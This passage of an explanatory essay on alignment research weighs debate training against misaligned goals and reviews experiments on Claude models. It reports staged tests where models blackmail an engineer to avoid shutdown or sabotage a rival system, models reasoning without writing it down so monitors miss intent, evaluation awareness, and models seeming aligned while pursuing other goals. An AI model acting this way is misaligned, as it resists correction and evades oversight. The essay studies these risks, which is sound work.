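4. From then on the system gets the same rewards whatever its goals are, so training no longer corrects them.

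If this is right, better rewards can't solve the problem once the third step has happened. Debate training would come too late for a model that had already acquired its goals elsewhere, and such a model would debate honestly as long as honesty served those goals. Anthropic similarly wrote in 2023 that scalable oversight, if it works, will produce models that look aligned even on very hard tests. Such results could mean the world is in a very optimistic scenario or in one of the most pessimistic ones, and Anthropic thinks only interpretability offers much chance of telling the two apart.

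Hubinger still lists work on oversight among the things developers need, along with interpretability and experiments on deliberately misaligned models. Hubinger and UK AISI disagree less than it first appears, since both expect that a correct reward won't guarantee the right goals. UK AISI thinks much important work, including research on alignment itself, can be done at low stakes, where goals matter less. Hubinger worries about systems that companies will want to put in charge of things. UK AISI's argument was never meant to cover an AI system that runs a company, because such a system can do lasting damage with one decision.

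One of Hubinger's reasons for calm was that the misaligned behaviour found so far was easy to detect, partly because models wrote their bad intentions into their reasoning. This reason had weakened by December 2026. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model.

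### Does trained honesty carry over to use?

The best evidence on this comes from attempts to stop Claude from misbehaving in staged tests, where a model might get the chance to blackmail an engineer who is about to shut it down, or to sabotage a rival system. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied older models that misbehaved fairly often in these tests.

The team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the model faced similar temptations and didn't give in. This reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the model's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1 per cent.

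A very different set of examples worked equally well with about a twenty-eighth as much text. In these, the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, rather than facing one itself. Training on them also improved the model's behaviour more in a separate, broader audit. Most of the improvement came from the quality of the explanations. The rate rose back to 19 per cent when the team left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave).

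A production model's good test score can be misleading. Leike counts it as a success that this kind of misbehaviour has stayed near zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that model had trained on temptations much like the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training across the field "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

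None of these experiments used debate, so they are only indirect evidence about it. They do suggest that good behaviour learned in one setting may not carry over to others, and a debate is an unusual setting. Debaters give reasons too, but Alice's reasons explain why an answer is correct, while the explanations that helped Claude were about why a certain way of acting is right. A model could get very good at explaining why answers are correct without learning anything about being honest when it has no opponent.

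The two approaches might work well together. Kutasov's team doesn't expect its methods to stop a model from exploiting faulty rewards, and says developers also need rewards that fit the constitution. Debate is meant to supply such rewards for work that people can't check. In the team's experiments, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution survived later reinforcement learning and grew. But that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, and nobody knows whether the benefits would survive debate training, which rewards winning.

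A more direct test would be to train a model by debate, then compare its error rate in debates with its error rate in ordinary work, where it has no reason to expect a debate. The questions would need to have known answers and not be recognisable to the model as a test. Hiding a test from a model is getting harder. Leike's team found that one training dataset had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being evaluated, and they had to remove that dataset.
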